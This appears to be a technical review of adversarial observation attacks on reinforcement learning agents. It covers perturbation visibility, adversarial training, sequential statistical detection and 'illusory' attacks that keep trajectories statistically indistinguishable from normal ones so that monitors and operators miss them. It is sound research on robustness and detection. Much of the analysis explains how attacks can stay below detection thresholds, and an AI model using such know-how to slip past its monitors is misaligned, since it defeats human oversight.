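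Half of the 30 LPIPS values for image changes are above 0.09, the average for Eddoubi and colleagues' photographs changed at a bound of 8/255. People flagged most of the bird photographs changed at that bound. The comparison is rough because the pictures and attacks were different, but it suggests that a fair number of the changes would be visible next to the original. All five perspective changes have LPIPS values below 0.045.

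The blur in Pong raises a different problem, because it may have erased the ball. A median over 3 by 3 pixels removes any object that covers fewer than five of the nine. In the simplified game frame described earlier, the ball is a square of four pixels, so this blur would delete it, and the loss would hardly raise the LPIPS distance. If something similar happened in Korkmaz's test, the agent's score of −21 at an LPIPS of 0.035 is weak evidence of fragility, since no agent can return a ball that is missing from its observations. Whether it happened depends on the size of the frame when Korkmaz blurred it. One of the adversarially trained agents scored about −13 under the same blur, which is higher than one would expect if the ball had vanished and left no other clue.

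#### What people would see

Sun and colleagues object that Korkmaz's changes are imperceptible only when they are small. They say that in Pong, people can easily detect a 3° rotation or a shift of one pixel in one direction and two in the other, and they print frames from several games to show this. Like Korkmaz, they did not test their claim on viewers. Neither judgment is independent, because Sun and colleagues were promoting a rival attack and Korkmaz was arguing against norm bounds.

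Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found a threshold of about 3.6° for noticing that a photograph has been rotated. Korkmaz's rotations in BankHeist, JamesBond and Riverraid are all below 2°, Pong's is close to the threshold at 3°, and TimePilot's is above it at 5°. A tilt is probably easier to see in a game with long straight edges than in a photograph. At 3°, a horizontal wall across a frame 84 pixels wide drops by more than four pixels from one side to the other, and in Pong it would no longer line up with the edge of the screen, so Sun and colleagues are likely right on this point.

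Alabau-Bosque and colleagues' threshold for shifts was 0.23 degrees of visual angle. If a frame 84 pixels wide takes up 10 degrees of a viewer's field of vision, one pixel is 0.12 degrees and two pixels are 0.24, so people would probably miss a shift of one pixel and might notice a shift of two. They would, however, need something to compare it with. An operator who sees only frames shifted by the same amount has no original for comparison and may take the new position for the normal one.

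When Sun and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with smaller changes, an ordinary Pong agent's score fell to −20 under a rotation of 1° and to −21 under a shift of one pixel. This is better evidence than Korkmaz's own figures for Pong, because changes this small are below the thresholds measured on photographs. Their pixel norms are still large, as always happens when a sharp edge moves. The experiments therefore give good reason to think that a norm bound of 8/255 leaves out changes that are both hard to notice and very harmful. They do not show that norm-bounded changes are easier to see, because a norm-bounded change of one grey level can do the same damage in Pong and is probably even harder to notice.

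The observer may also be an automatic detector. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, built one from the agent's own network. It examines how sharply a measure of the agent's choice of action curves around an observation, and they report that it works even when the attacker designs the perturbation to evade it. A detector like this does not use LPIPS or a norm, and it may catch noise that no person could see but miss a tilt that a person would notice.

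### Does training against norm-bounded changes help?

Korkmaz tested two kinds of adversarially trained agent on BankHeist and Pong. SA-DDQN uses Zhang and colleagues' training penalty. If a* is the best action on the true observation s, the penalty is

max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

The inner part finds the observation in the ball where another action comes closest to beating a*, or beats it by the most. Once a* leads every other action by at least c throughout the ball, the training stops widening the gap. The second method, RADIAL, calculates upper and lower bounds on each action's Q-value over the ball. It adds a penalty when the ranges for a good action and a worse one overlap, because the agent might then choose the worse one.

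Korkmaz applied the same image changes at the same settings as before. The table gives the impact of three of them:

| Change | Game | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | BankHeist | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 |
| Brightness and contrast | Pong | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression artefacts | BankHeist | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Compression artefacts | Pong | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
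| Blur | BankHeist | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 |
| Blur | Pong | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |

Rotation, shift and perspective had an impact of about 0.99 or more on every agent in both games. The impact was above 0.8 in 23 of the 24 tests on adversarially trained agents. This strongly supports the claim that training within a norm bound gives little protection against these changes.

The exception is blur in BankHeist, which ruined the ordinary agent's performance but hardly affected the SA-DDQN agent. Under Korkmaz's stricter definition, a high-sensitivity direction for a group of agents has to work against all of them, so this blur is not one for the three agents together.

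#### Can adversarial training make agents worse?

Korkmaz also makes the stronger claim that adversarially trained agents are less robust than ordinary ones. The table cannot settle this, because the changes are so strong that almost every agent scores close to the minimum. Across the 12 combinations of six changes and two games, SA-DDQN did better than ordinary training in five, worse in four and equally well in three. RADIAL did better in three, worse in seven and equally well in two. Apart from the blurs, most of these differences are tiny.

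A second test gives better evidence. Korkmaz varied the strength of four of the changes (brightness, contrast, rotation and compression artefacts). When brightness rose by 3.1 to 20 grey levels, the adversarially trained agent's performance collapsed, with an impact close to 1, while the ordinary agent's hardly fell. People are very unlikely to notice a rise of three levels over a whole frame. On this test, adversarial training seems to have created a weakness that the ordinary agent did not have.

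The agents' weakness to brightness changes has little to do with the shortcomings of norms as a measure of visibility. Raising every pixel by 3.1 grey levels has an l_infinity norm of 3.1/255, well inside the usual bound of 8/255. If Korkmaz's agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' bound of one grey level, the change was outside the ball they had trained on, but a larger ball would have included it. No ball of reasonable size can include a shift or a rotation. The shift and rotation results are therefore a warning about norm bounds in general, while the brightness result is a warning only about training with very small ones.

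Korkmaz's online summary of the paper overstates the robustness of standard reinforcement learning by calling it "robust to imperceptible natural perturbations". The ordinary Pong agent's score fell to −20.9 under a change of perspective that the paper describes as imperceptible.

#### An explanation from spatial frequencies

Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training fails because it covers only one kind of detail. Any picture is a sum of waves of light and dark. Low-frequency waves make up broad areas of brightness, and high-frequency waves make up edges and fine texture. If F(u, v) is the strength of the wave with frequency u in one direction and v in the other, the energy at frequency f is

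E(f) = Σ |F(u, v)|², summed over all waves for which the larger of u and v is f

In Riverraid, the Carlini-Wagner attack increased the energy at high frequencies, while compression artefacts reduced it. Changes in brightness and contrast reduced the energy at low frequencies, as did changes in perspective. Korkmaz argues that an agent trained only against high-frequency noise becomes more vulnerable to changes elsewhere in the spectrum.

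This is plausible for brightness, and it might also explain the odd result for blur. An agent that has learned to ignore fine detail should not do worse when blur removes it, and the SA-DDQN agent behaved this way in BankHeist. But compression artefacts also remove fine detail, and they had an impact of 0.960 on the same agent. RADIAL, which trains against the same kind of noise, gained nothing against blur in BankHeist. The spectra show that the changes differ, but showing that the differences cause the failures would take another experiment, such as training agents against noise limited to one band of frequencies and testing them on the other bands.

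The direction of the brightness effect also depends on the settings. Korkmaz darkened Riverraid with β = −275, which lowers the energy at low frequencies. In Pong, β was +40, which raised the average brightness and would raise that energy too.

#### What later tests found

Sun and colleagues repeated the test with four of the six changes, on Pong and Freeway, a game that Korkmaz did not use. The scores below are for ordinary agents and for agents with Zhang and colleagues' defence. The ordinary agents scored 21 in Pong and 34.1 in Freeway when the observations were unchanged.

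| Change | Pong: ordinary | Pong: defended | Freeway: ordinary | Freeway: defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 23 | 25 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 18 | 27 |
| Rotation by 1° | −20 | −18 | 26.6 | 21 |
| Shift by one pixel | −21 | −21 | 26 | 24 |

The changes again ruined the ordinary Pong agent's play, which confirms Korkmaz's basic finding. They did much less harm in Freeway, where the one-pixel shift lowered the ordinary agent's score by about a quarter. The near-total losses in Korkmaz's experiment may therefore not be typical of Atari games.

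The results mostly did not support the claim that adversarial training makes agents worse. The defended agent scored higher than the ordinary one in five of the eight cases and lower in only two, both in Freeway. In Pong, it still won by 11 points under a change of brightness and contrast that made the ordinary agent lose every point. Korkmaz's brightness test would suggest the opposite, but the two tests may have used different settings, and Korkmaz's varied brightness separately from contrast. The safest conclusion seems to be that adversarial training does little against rotations and shifts, and that its effect under brightness changes and blur varies from case to case.

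Korkmaz repeated the stronger claim in a later workshop paper, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning is Neither Robust Nor Safe*, which also reports that adversarially trained agents generalise less well than ordinary ones. Because both papers have the same author, the second adds less support for the claim than an independent test would.

Training a defence on rotations and shifts seems to help it withstand them. Sun and colleagues tested a defence called DMBP, which uses a generative model to reconstruct the true observation from what the agent has recently received. After they added random rotations and shifts to its training, the Pong agent scored 20 under a 3° rotation and 18.8 under a shift of two pixels by one. The same settings had reduced the scores of Korkmaz's agents to around −21. Rotating or shifting a Pong frame keeps the ball and paddles in the same positions relative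 to one another, so the information the agent needs is still there to recover.

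## What changes when observations arrive in sequence

Korkmaz measured LPIPS one frame at a time and averaged the results, and a norm bound also limits each observation separately. But an operator or a monitoring program receives thousands of observations in sequence. A change too faint to detect in one observation may become obvious over a thousand, and observations that each look normal may arrive in an impossible order.

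### Evidence adds up

Suppose a sensor reports the position of a stationary cart with normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and an attacker adds 0.1σ to every reading. A monitor is given the cart's true position and has to determine whether an attack is under way. Changed and unchanged readings differ on average by 0.1 standard deviations, which is a d-prime of 0.1. If attacks occur half the time, the monitor's best answer from a single reading is right only 52% of the time.

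With n readings, the monitor can average them. Independent errors partly cancel, so the average has a standard deviation of σ/√n, while the shift is still 0.1σ. Therefore d′ is 0.1√n, and the share of correct answers is Φ(d′/2).

| Readings | d-prime | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 69% |
| 400 | 2.0 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 94% |

No reading changes by more than 0.1σ in any row, so a bound on each reading does not distinguish the four cases. The l_2 norm of the whole sequence of changes does grow, and in this example it equals σ times d-prime. A possible fix is therefore to apply norm bounds to whole episodes.

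This works only if the errors are independent, and real errors often aren't. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of dust on a robot's camera lens, which distorts successive readings in the same way. They simulate such errors by making each one φ times the previous error plus a new random term, with φ = 0.95 in their illustration.

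If the cart's sensor behaves like this, a reading that is too high will probably be followed by another, with or without an attacker. 1,000 readings then provide only as much evidence of a constant shift as about 27 independent ones would. D-prime falls from 3.2 to 0.5, and the monitor is right 60% of the time.

An attacker could instead alternate, adding 0.1σ to one reading and subtracting 0.1σ from the next. If the monitor subtracts 0.95 times the previous reading from each new one, random errors of only 0.31σ remain. This subtraction shrinks a constant shift to 0.005σ (0.1σ − 0.095σ) but nearly doubles an alternating one, to 0.195σ. Over 1,000 readings, a monitor that tested for the alternating pattern would have a d-prime of about 20, which makes detection almost certain. The constant shift is hard to detect, even though it has the same l_p norms as the alternating one, both at each step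 and over the whole episode.

### Likelihood ratios and KL divergence

Averaging suits a constant shift in independent noise. For the general case, Franzmeyer and colleagues draw on the statistical theory of hypothesis testing. Let P₀ be the distribution of readings without an attack and P₁ the distribution with one. A test can go wrong by raising a false alarm, with probability α, or by missing an attack, with probability β. The Neyman-Pearson theorem says that no test with the same α misses fewer attacks than one based on the likelihood ratio, P₁(x)/P₀(x), which is how many times more probable the readings x are under attack. For a sequence, the logarithms of the ratios add up:

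log-likelihood ratio = Σ_t log [P₁(x_t) / P₀(x_t)]

If the readings depend on one another, each probability must take the earlier readings into account.

For the cart with independent errors, a reading that is x above the true position adds 0.1x/σ − 0.005 to the sum. Under attack, x averages 0.1σ, so the sum grows by 0.005 per reading on average, and without an attack it falls by the same amount. The KL divergence is the average growth under attack. In general, KL(P‖Q) is the average of log [P(x)/Q(x)] when x comes from P, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Here it is 0.005 nats per reading, or 5 nats over 1,000 readings. After 1,000 readings, the sum averages +5 under attack and −5 without one, with a standard deviation of 3.2 in both cases, which gives the same d-prime of 3.2 as before.

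KL divergence also limits every possible test, including tests nobody has thought of yet. For any test, the two error rates must satisfy

α log [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log [(1 − α) / β] ≤ KL(P₀‖P₁)

If the divergence is zero, no test does better than guessing. At 0.005 nats, a test with equal error rates can be right at most 52.5% of the time, close to the 52% that the monitor achieves. At 5 nats the limit is 99.4%, while the best test for the cart reaches only 94%. A small divergence therefore guarantees that an attack is hard to detect, but a large one isn't enough to determine exactly how easy detection is.

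A monitor can multiply the likelihood ratios together as readings arrive and raise an alarm when the product reaches 1/α, without deciding in advance how many readings to collect. If there is no attack, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most α, even if the readings are not independent. With α at 1%, the product has to reach 100, whose natural logarithm is about 4.6. If the divergence is 0.005 nats per reading, this takes about 920 readings on average. Doubling the shift quadruples the divergence and reduces the average to about 230 readings.

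The monitor requires an assumption about how an attack would change the readings. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) handles this by averaging the likelihood ratio over many possible strengths of attack. Its test is for safety failures rather than altered observations, but the same calculation applies. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applied sequential tests to agents' rewards and likewise found that smaller drops took more data to detect.

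CUSUM is a common test when an attack may start at any time. It keeps a running sum of the evidence for an attack and resets the sum to zero whenever it turns negative, so a long quiet period doesn't cancel out the first signs of an attack.

Many detectors for agents don't use this evidence, because they test each step alone by comparing the predicted state with the one that arrives. Nasvytis and colleagues found that leading detectors of this kind missed noise that was correlated over time. They built a detector that analyzes recent readings as a series, including their peaks, frequencies and correlations, and it detected this noise reliably. Adding CUSUM shortened the time to detection. However, they tested random noise, and an attacker could design a perturbation to avoid the features this detector measures.

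### Impossible sequences

Someone could shuffle the frames of a Pong game without altering any pixels. A detector that judged each frame separately would find nothing wrong, but a person would notice at once that the ball was jumping around the screen.

A program can process a whole video and still make little use of the order of its frames. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) shuffled chunks of expert videos, or repeated frames, and gave the results to models that score how well a video shows a task being done. These models are not attack detectors. One of them, VIPER, reacted to the shuffling but gave higher scores to videos with repeated frames. Another, Diffusion Reward, hardly changed its scores in either case.

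The order of observations is most useful for detecting an attack when the environment is deterministic and the monitor knows its rules exactly. In a common simulator of the cart and pole, which moves forward in steps of 0.02 seconds, each set of four numbers follows exactly from the previous set and the agent's push. Suppose an attacker adds 0.01 radians (about half a degree) to every reading of the angle and leaves the other three numbers alone. A pole that leans further falls faster, so the reported pole should gain about 0.003 radians per second more speed at each step than it does. A program with the simulator's equations can detect this mismatch after one step, even though the perturbation is tiny and never changes, because such a pair of readings has probability zero without an attack.

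In principle, then, any departure from the predicted next observation reveals the attack, however small its norm. In practice, friction, draughts and sensor noise can hide a small mismatch on a real pole for a while, so the monitor must again accumulate evidence. An attacker can also avoid departures altogether by making up a sequence that obeys the rules from the first observation on. That requires history alignment, which is not part of any per-frame bound. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), a study of power grids, states that changed observations must be plausible both individually and given the previous observation.

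### Flicker

In video, the most familiar sign of a badly ordered perturbation is flicker. Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, attacked networks that recognise actions in 90-frame clips by tinting each frame evenly. Nothing in a single frame looks odd, since a change of lighting could have the same effect. They used two measures, both as percentages of the full brightness range:

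- Thickness is the average size of the perturbation.
- Roughness is the average size of its change from one frame to the next.

Two attacks on the same clip of a juggler both fooled the network. One kept thickness low and the other kept roughness low.

| Attack on the juggling clip | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|
| Low thickness | 2.97% | 4.84% |
| Low roughness | 7.45% | 2.20% |

Pony and colleagues judged the low-roughness attack less noticeable, although its average change was more than twice as large (about 19 grey levels against 8). If they are right, a limit on average size would exclude the less noticeable attack and allow the more noticeable one. They published the clips but reported only their own judgement, which is believable because people get used to a steady tint but not to a flashing one.

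Per-frame measures can largely miss an increase in flicker. *FeatureFool* (2025) measures flicker by following the motion in a video from one frame to the next and recording how badly the frames match after accounting for that motion. Raising the strength setting of its attack on one network from 0.1 to 0.4 increased this flicker index from 2.0 to 3.8, but lowered SSIM, a per-frame measure of similarity, only from 0.92 to 0.89. The attack's success rate rose from 29% to 70%.

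### Limits on how fast a perturbation may change

An obvious remedy is to bound the change in the perturbation as well as its size. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, require both

‖δ_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖δ_{t+1} − δ_t‖ ≤ ε̄

Liang and colleagues usually set ε̄, the limit on how much the perturbation can change from one step to the next, to a fifth of ε. Above 2ε this limit has no effect, because two perturbations of size ε can never differ by more than that. Their aim was to make attacks realistic rather than hard to detect. Their example is wind, which does not blow hard from the south-east at one moment and from the north-west at the next.

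The extra limit does not necessarily make attacks weaker. A robot pushed steadily to one side is more likely to fall than one pushed alternately left and right. Liang and colleagues tested this on simulated walking and running robots, and one agent with an existing defence did worse when the attacker had to keep ε̄ small than when ε̄ was large. A larger ε̄ gives the attacker more options, which cannot weaken the best possible attack, so the search for attacks must have worked better in the smaller space. Agents they trained against coupled attacks scored 45% higher under such attacks than agents with the strongest earlier defence.

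How well the coupled bound measures what a monitor would notice depends on how correlated the sensor's errors are. With ε = 0.1σ and ε̄ = 0.02σ, it allows the constant shift of the cart's readings and forbids the alternating one. If the errors are strongly correlated, this makes sense because the alternating shift is easier to detect. If they are independent, a monitor that knows the pattern detects both shifts equally well, so there is no good reason to forbid only one. *TCRL* (2026) adjusts the limit at each step to the size of the previous perturbation, but still does not account for how the sensor's natural errors behave.

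A smooth perturbation is also different from a smooth observation. If the pole tips slowly and the attacker keeps repeating an old reading, the perturbation grows only as fast as the pole moves, so it may stay within both limits for some time. But a pole that stays still while the cart jerks about is plainly wrong. Conversely, if the attacker shows the Pong ball one pixel to the left throughout a rally, the perturbation changes abruptly whenever the ball moves, but the game still runs smoothly on screen.

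Attackers also have reasons other than stealth to coordinate their perturbations. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes each perturbation depend on earlier ones to lower the agent's return further, and still relies on an l_2 bound at each step "to ensure imperceptibility". Perturbations that are consistent over time are also harder to filter out. *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (2026) adds perturbations to videos to stop others from training video generators on them. Simple filters that smooth a video over time erased the protection when the perturbations were inconsistent over time, but only slightly weakened consistent ones.

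### Six attacks with the same bound

*CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks on DreamerV3, an agent that plans with a learned world model and keeps a memory of earlier frames. The tasks were Pong, the survival game Crafter, and making a simulated figure walk. Every attack had the same l_infinity bound of 24/255 per frame. Flicker in the table is the average change per pixel in the perturbation from one frame to the next, and it can be at most 48 on the 0 to 255 scale.

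| Attack | Walker: flicker | Walker: SSIM | Pong: flicker | Pong: SSIM | Crafter: flicker | Crafter: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 9.13 | 0.75 | 4.36 | 0.86 | 6.25 | 0.87 |
| UAP-RL | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| PA-AD | 19.97 | 0.35 | 4.03 | 0.70 | 8.12 | 0.48 |
| Illusory | 10.97 | 0.45 | 9.57 | 0.60 | 19.99 | 0.50 |
| DAPGD | 12.31 | 0.50 | 17.19 | 0.72 | 33.64 | 0.53 |
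| CIVA | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.97 |

The bound is almost no guide to flicker, which ranges from 0 to 20 on the walker and from 0 to 34 in Crafter, and it is little guide to SSIM. The two measures also rank attacks differently. In Pong, UAP-RL adds the same fixed pattern to every frame, so it has no flicker, but it has the lowest SSIM. DAPGD has by far the most flicker and the second-highest SSIM.

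Wang and colleagues' own attack, CIVA, combines a few fixed patterns and changes the mixture gradually. It cut the Pong score from 21 to 3, compared with 7 for the next best attack, and was at least as damaging as any other on the remaining tasks. The smoothing barely weakened the attack. Without it, the walker's score fell by 26.8% instead of 26.1%, while flicker rose from 0.65 to 1.75. When Wang and colleagues let the attack choose every pixel freely in each frame, flicker rose to 3.2 but SSIM improved from 0.71 to 0.91, so this version would seem stealthier to a reader who looked only at SSIM.

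A program calculated all these figures from five episodes per attack, without human viewers. The bound is three times the 8/255 at which people flagged most of the altered bird photographs, so some of these attacks may be easy to see despite flickering little. Low flicker also helps a monitor in one respect, because averaging many frames brings out a pattern that stays fixed while the scene moves, just as averaging revealed the constant shift in the cart's readings. The row labelled "Illusory" reports a frame-by-frame adaptation of Franzmeyer and colleagues' attack. It penalises distance from a predicted frame instead of limiting the KL divergence of whole trajectories, so its heavy flicker is not evidence that their attack flickers heavily.

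### What people notice in attacked video

Franzmeyer and colleagues showed ten people one ordinary video each of the cart and pole and a swinging pendulum, then a mixture of attacked and unattacked videos. They had to judge whether each video showed the same system as the introduction. They identified two kinds of norm-bounded attack with high accuracy, though nobody had told them about attacks. This is good evidence that people notice disrupted motion in a simple system, but it does not show how much of the effect came from the order of the observations rather than the size of the changes.

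Larger studies have mostly measured something other than flicker. In *Can Tainted Pixels Expose Deepfake Videos?* (2026), 40 people judged whether videos of faces looked suspicious or fake. They flagged 0.8% of the clean videos and 3.26% of those with a protective perturbation. The paper concludes that the perturbation has no noticeable effect on quality, but these rates give a small but nonzero d-prime of about 0.6. In *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing* (2024), 100 people rated how natural attacked videos looked and whether the attack affected their meaning, which can stay the same even when a video flickers badly.

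Researchers who attack programs that recognise human movement have tested motion more directly, using animated skeletons. In *Bones of Contention* (2025), 80 people rated attacked and clean movements similarly for consistency, naturalness and realness. The quality of the recordings also matters. *BASAR* (2021) excluded two noisy collections because people struggled to tell whether the movements in them had been attacked. *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack* (2021) excluded one of them because the original movements already jittered. An attack that looks smooth enough on jittery recordings might therefore stand out on clean ones.

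A direct test would be to show viewers videos with attacks that are the same size in each frame but flicker by different amounts, and ask them which videos had been altered. Wang and colleagues' six attacks would be suitable once their average sizes were matched.

### Agents without memory

One objection is that this evidence does not matter to an agent that cannot use it. In Zhang and colleagues' framework, the agent picks its action from the current observation alone, so it would act the same on a given frame whether the game's frames were shuffled or in order. A separate set of allowed observations at each step is the right tool for working out how badly such an agent can fail, without asking whether the sequence makes sense.

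This is correct about the agent, but whether an attack is imperceptible depends on everyone who might notice it, and a separate monitor can keep a full record even if the agent keeps none. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) describes a monitor that predicts the current frame from several earlier frames and actions. It compares the agent's choice on the predicted frame with its choice on the frame that arrived, and treats a large difference as a sign of attack. The agent needs no memory or retraining for this.

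Many agents also have some memory. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) describes the common practice of feeding an agent its last few observations together, as Huang and colleagues did with four frames of Pong. Four frames are enough to show that a ball has jumped, but far too few to detect a shift of 0.1σ. An agent that learns only from its score also has no particular reason to treat a jumping ball as a sign of tampering. DreamerV3 has a longer memory, and Wang and colleagues think that it dilutes isolated noise, which would explain why their attack did less damage when it chose each frame's pixels freely. The longer memory makes the agent somewhat harder to fool, but the agent still doesn't report that an observation has changed.

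An attack on an unmonitored agent shows how much damage false observations can do, but not whether anyone would have noticed them. The power-grid study reports that none of the attack papers it reviewed had tested whether their attacks were stealthy.

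## Statistical indistinguishability of whole trajectories

An attacker who makes up a whole history, starting with the first observation, can hide everything that is really happening without breaking any rule of the environment. The made-up observations may be far from the true ones, in which case a tight norm bound would exclude them. Franzmeyer and colleagues (first posted 2022; ICLR 2024) replace the norm with a limit on the KL divergence between the distributions of trajectories that the agent observes with and without the attack. This divergence bounds how well any test can tell the two distributions apart.

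They concentrate on detection partly because finding the agent's best policy against the attacker is intractable. They show that this is true even when the agent knows the attacker's strategy, because the attacker may have any amount of memory. An agent that only recognises an attack can still shut down or call for help.

### The definition

An attacker ν chooses each observation using the true state and everything the agent has received and done so far. Zhang and colleagues' attacker uses only the current state, so it cannot keep its observations consistent from one step to the next.

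Without an attack, the probability of a trajectory τ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …) is

ρ(τ) = p(o₀) × Π_t π(a_t | history) p(o_{t+1} | o_t, a_t)

Under attack it is

ρ_ν(τ) = q(o₀) × Π_t π(a_t | history) q(o_{t+1} | history)

where q is the probability that the attacker shows an observation, averaged over the true states that the agent cannot observe. An attack is ε-illusory if

KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ ε

A perfect illusory attack has a divergence of zero and still changes what really happens.

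The policy π appears in both formulas, so it cancels when one divides them:

log [ρ(τ) / ρ_ν(τ)] = log [p(o₀) / q(o₀)] + Σ_t log [p(o_{t+1} | o_t, a_t) / q(o_{t+1} | history)]

The first term compares how episodes start. Each later term compares how likely the next observation is given what came before, and so measures history alignment. None of the terms includes the true state, so none measures its distance from what the attacker shows.

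An earlier version of the paper splits the monitor's job into three tests: every observation must be a possible state, each must follow from the last observation and action with the right probability, and nothing before the last observation may help to predict the next one, since the environment is Markov. Suppose random gusts of wind push the pole, and an attacker reports the same ten gusts over and over. The second test finds nothing because each gust is as likely as it should be, but the third test detects the repetition.

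Real attackers have used a crude version of this idea. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite attacks that fed old recordings to surveillance cameras, and Stuxnet, which replayed old readings to an industrial control panel. A recording goes unnoticed as long as nobody touches the controls. If an agent pushes the cart harder and the readings continue as before, they no longer follow from its actions, and the divergence is large.

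Perfect illusory attacks are not always possible. If the pole in a deterministic simulator always started in the same position, that position and the agent's pushes would determine every later observation, so only the true sequence would have zero divergence. A perfect attack therefore needs some randomness, such as a starting position that varies.

### Hidden messages and late alarms

The measure comes from research on steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent, such as a holiday photograph. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats an inspector's search for such messages as a hypothesis test. If P_C is the distribution of ordinary photographs and P_S the distribution of photographs with hidden messages, then KL(P_C ‖ P_S) measures how secure the hiding method is. The inspector knows what photographs are generally like but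 does not have the original. Most people who monitor an agent are in the same position.

At zero divergence, the inspector has "no advantage over merely guessing" (Cachin, 1998). Franzmeyer and colleagues slightly overstate this by saying that the false-alarm rate α and the miss rate β must then each be one half. The inequality between error rates and KL divergence in the previous section requires only that α + β = 1, so the detection rate for a perfect attack equals the false-alarm rate. A monitor that tosses a coin has α = β = 1/2, but one that never raises an alarm has α = 0 and β = 1, and one tuned to 3% false alarms would miss 97% of perfect attacks.

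Control theorists had already applied the idea to attacks on an agent's actions. In such an attack the agent orders one thing and the environment receives another. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, object that a norm limit "does not take into account the dynamic nature" of the process, and that it only makes sense if the victim has a reference signal to compare with. They limit an information rate instead:

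I = average over states s and actions a of KL(P_attack(s, a) ‖ P(s, a))

Here P(s, a) is the normal distribution of the next state, and P_attack(s, a) is its distribution when the attacker interferes.

A monitor allowed an average of one false alarm every T steps needs at least about ln(T)/I steps to detect the attack, where I is the rate. The CUSUM test comes close to this minimum when T is large. With one false alarm every 10,000 steps and a rate of 0.21 nats per step, the minimum delay is about 44 steps, and halving the rate doubles it.

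Russo and Proutiere tested this on a warehouse that restocks under uncertain demand. One attack could change each order by at most three units, and another had an information limit of 0.21. They did similar damage, but the second took roughly three times as long to detect. The comparison favored the first attack, because the researchers had to bar it from some orders to keep its information rate finite. They also found that the best stealthy attacks are random, since an attack that always does the same thing in the same situation creates a pattern the monitor can find.

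#### Which distribution comes first

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the two papers put the distributions in opposite orders. Franzmeyer and colleagues, like Cachin, put the ordinary distribution first. Suppose an attack on Pong is indistinguishable from ordinary play in nine episodes out of ten but makes the ball jump across the screen in the tenth. With the ordinary distribution first, the divergence is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats. Russo and Proutiere put the attacked distribution first, which makes the divergence infinite because the attack sometimes produces trajectories that never occur in an ordinary game.

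The two values apply to different lengths of monitoring. A monitor that watches a single episode has only a one-in-ten chance of seeing a jump, however good it is. One that watches for weeks is certain to see a jump eventually, and a single jump is conclusive. The second value matters more to an attacker who wants to stay hidden for a long time, so Franzmeyer and colleagues' limit is too lenient on rare blunders.

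Later work on control systems also puts the attacked distribution first in the KL divergence. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) justifies using this divergence with the Chernoff–Stein lemma. Under the lemma, if one kind of error is held fixed, the other falls roughly as e^(−nD) after n independent observations, where D is the divergence per observation. This rate describes the long run, and *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025), which uses the same measure, warns that it may not be appropriate over a finite period. The jumping ball shows why, since its divergence is infinite but the attack still has a 90% chance of going unnoticed for one episode.

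### A one-step example

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate their limit with an environment that lasts a single step. It starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the agent must choose the action that suits the state. The returns in their figure are consistent with rewards of 2 for the right action in state 1, 1/2 for the right action in state 2, and 0 for a wrong action. An undisturbed agent would then average (1/3 × 2) + (2/3 × 1/2) = 1.

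The most damaging attack always reports the wrong state, which reduces the return to zero. But the agent now observes state 1 two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. The divergence is

(1/3) ln [(1/3) / (2/3)] + (2/3) ln [(2/3) / (1/3)] = (1/3) ln 2 ≈ 0.23 nats

A perfect attack must keep the usual proportions of observations. It always reports state 1 as state 2, and reports state 2 as state 1 half of the time. The agent still observes state 1 in a third of episodes, but never when the true state is 1. It acts correctly only when the attacker reports state 2 truthfully, which happens in a third of episodes, so its return is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

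Some attacks fall in between. The last column of the table gives the average number of episodes a monitor that multiplies likelihood ratios needs to reach odds of 100 to 1 that an attack is under way.

| Attack | Agent observes state 1 | Divergence (nats) | Return | Episodes to 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Perfect | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | Never |
| Intermediate | 1/2 | 0.06 | 1/12 | About 80 |
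| Always wrong | 2/3 | 0.23 | 0 | About 20 |

The attacker can do five-sixths of the possible damage without any risk of statistical detection, and risks detection only for the last sixth. A norm bound cannot represent this trade-off. If the states are the numbers 1 and 2, every false report has size 1, so a bound below 1 rules out all three attacks and a bound of 1 allows all three.

The table also shows that ε applies to a single episode. An attack with a divergence of 0.06 is nearly undetectable in one episode, but the evidence adds up over 80 episodes, just as it did over the readings of the cart's position. An attacker who plans to attack every day therefore needs a much smaller ε than one who attacks once.

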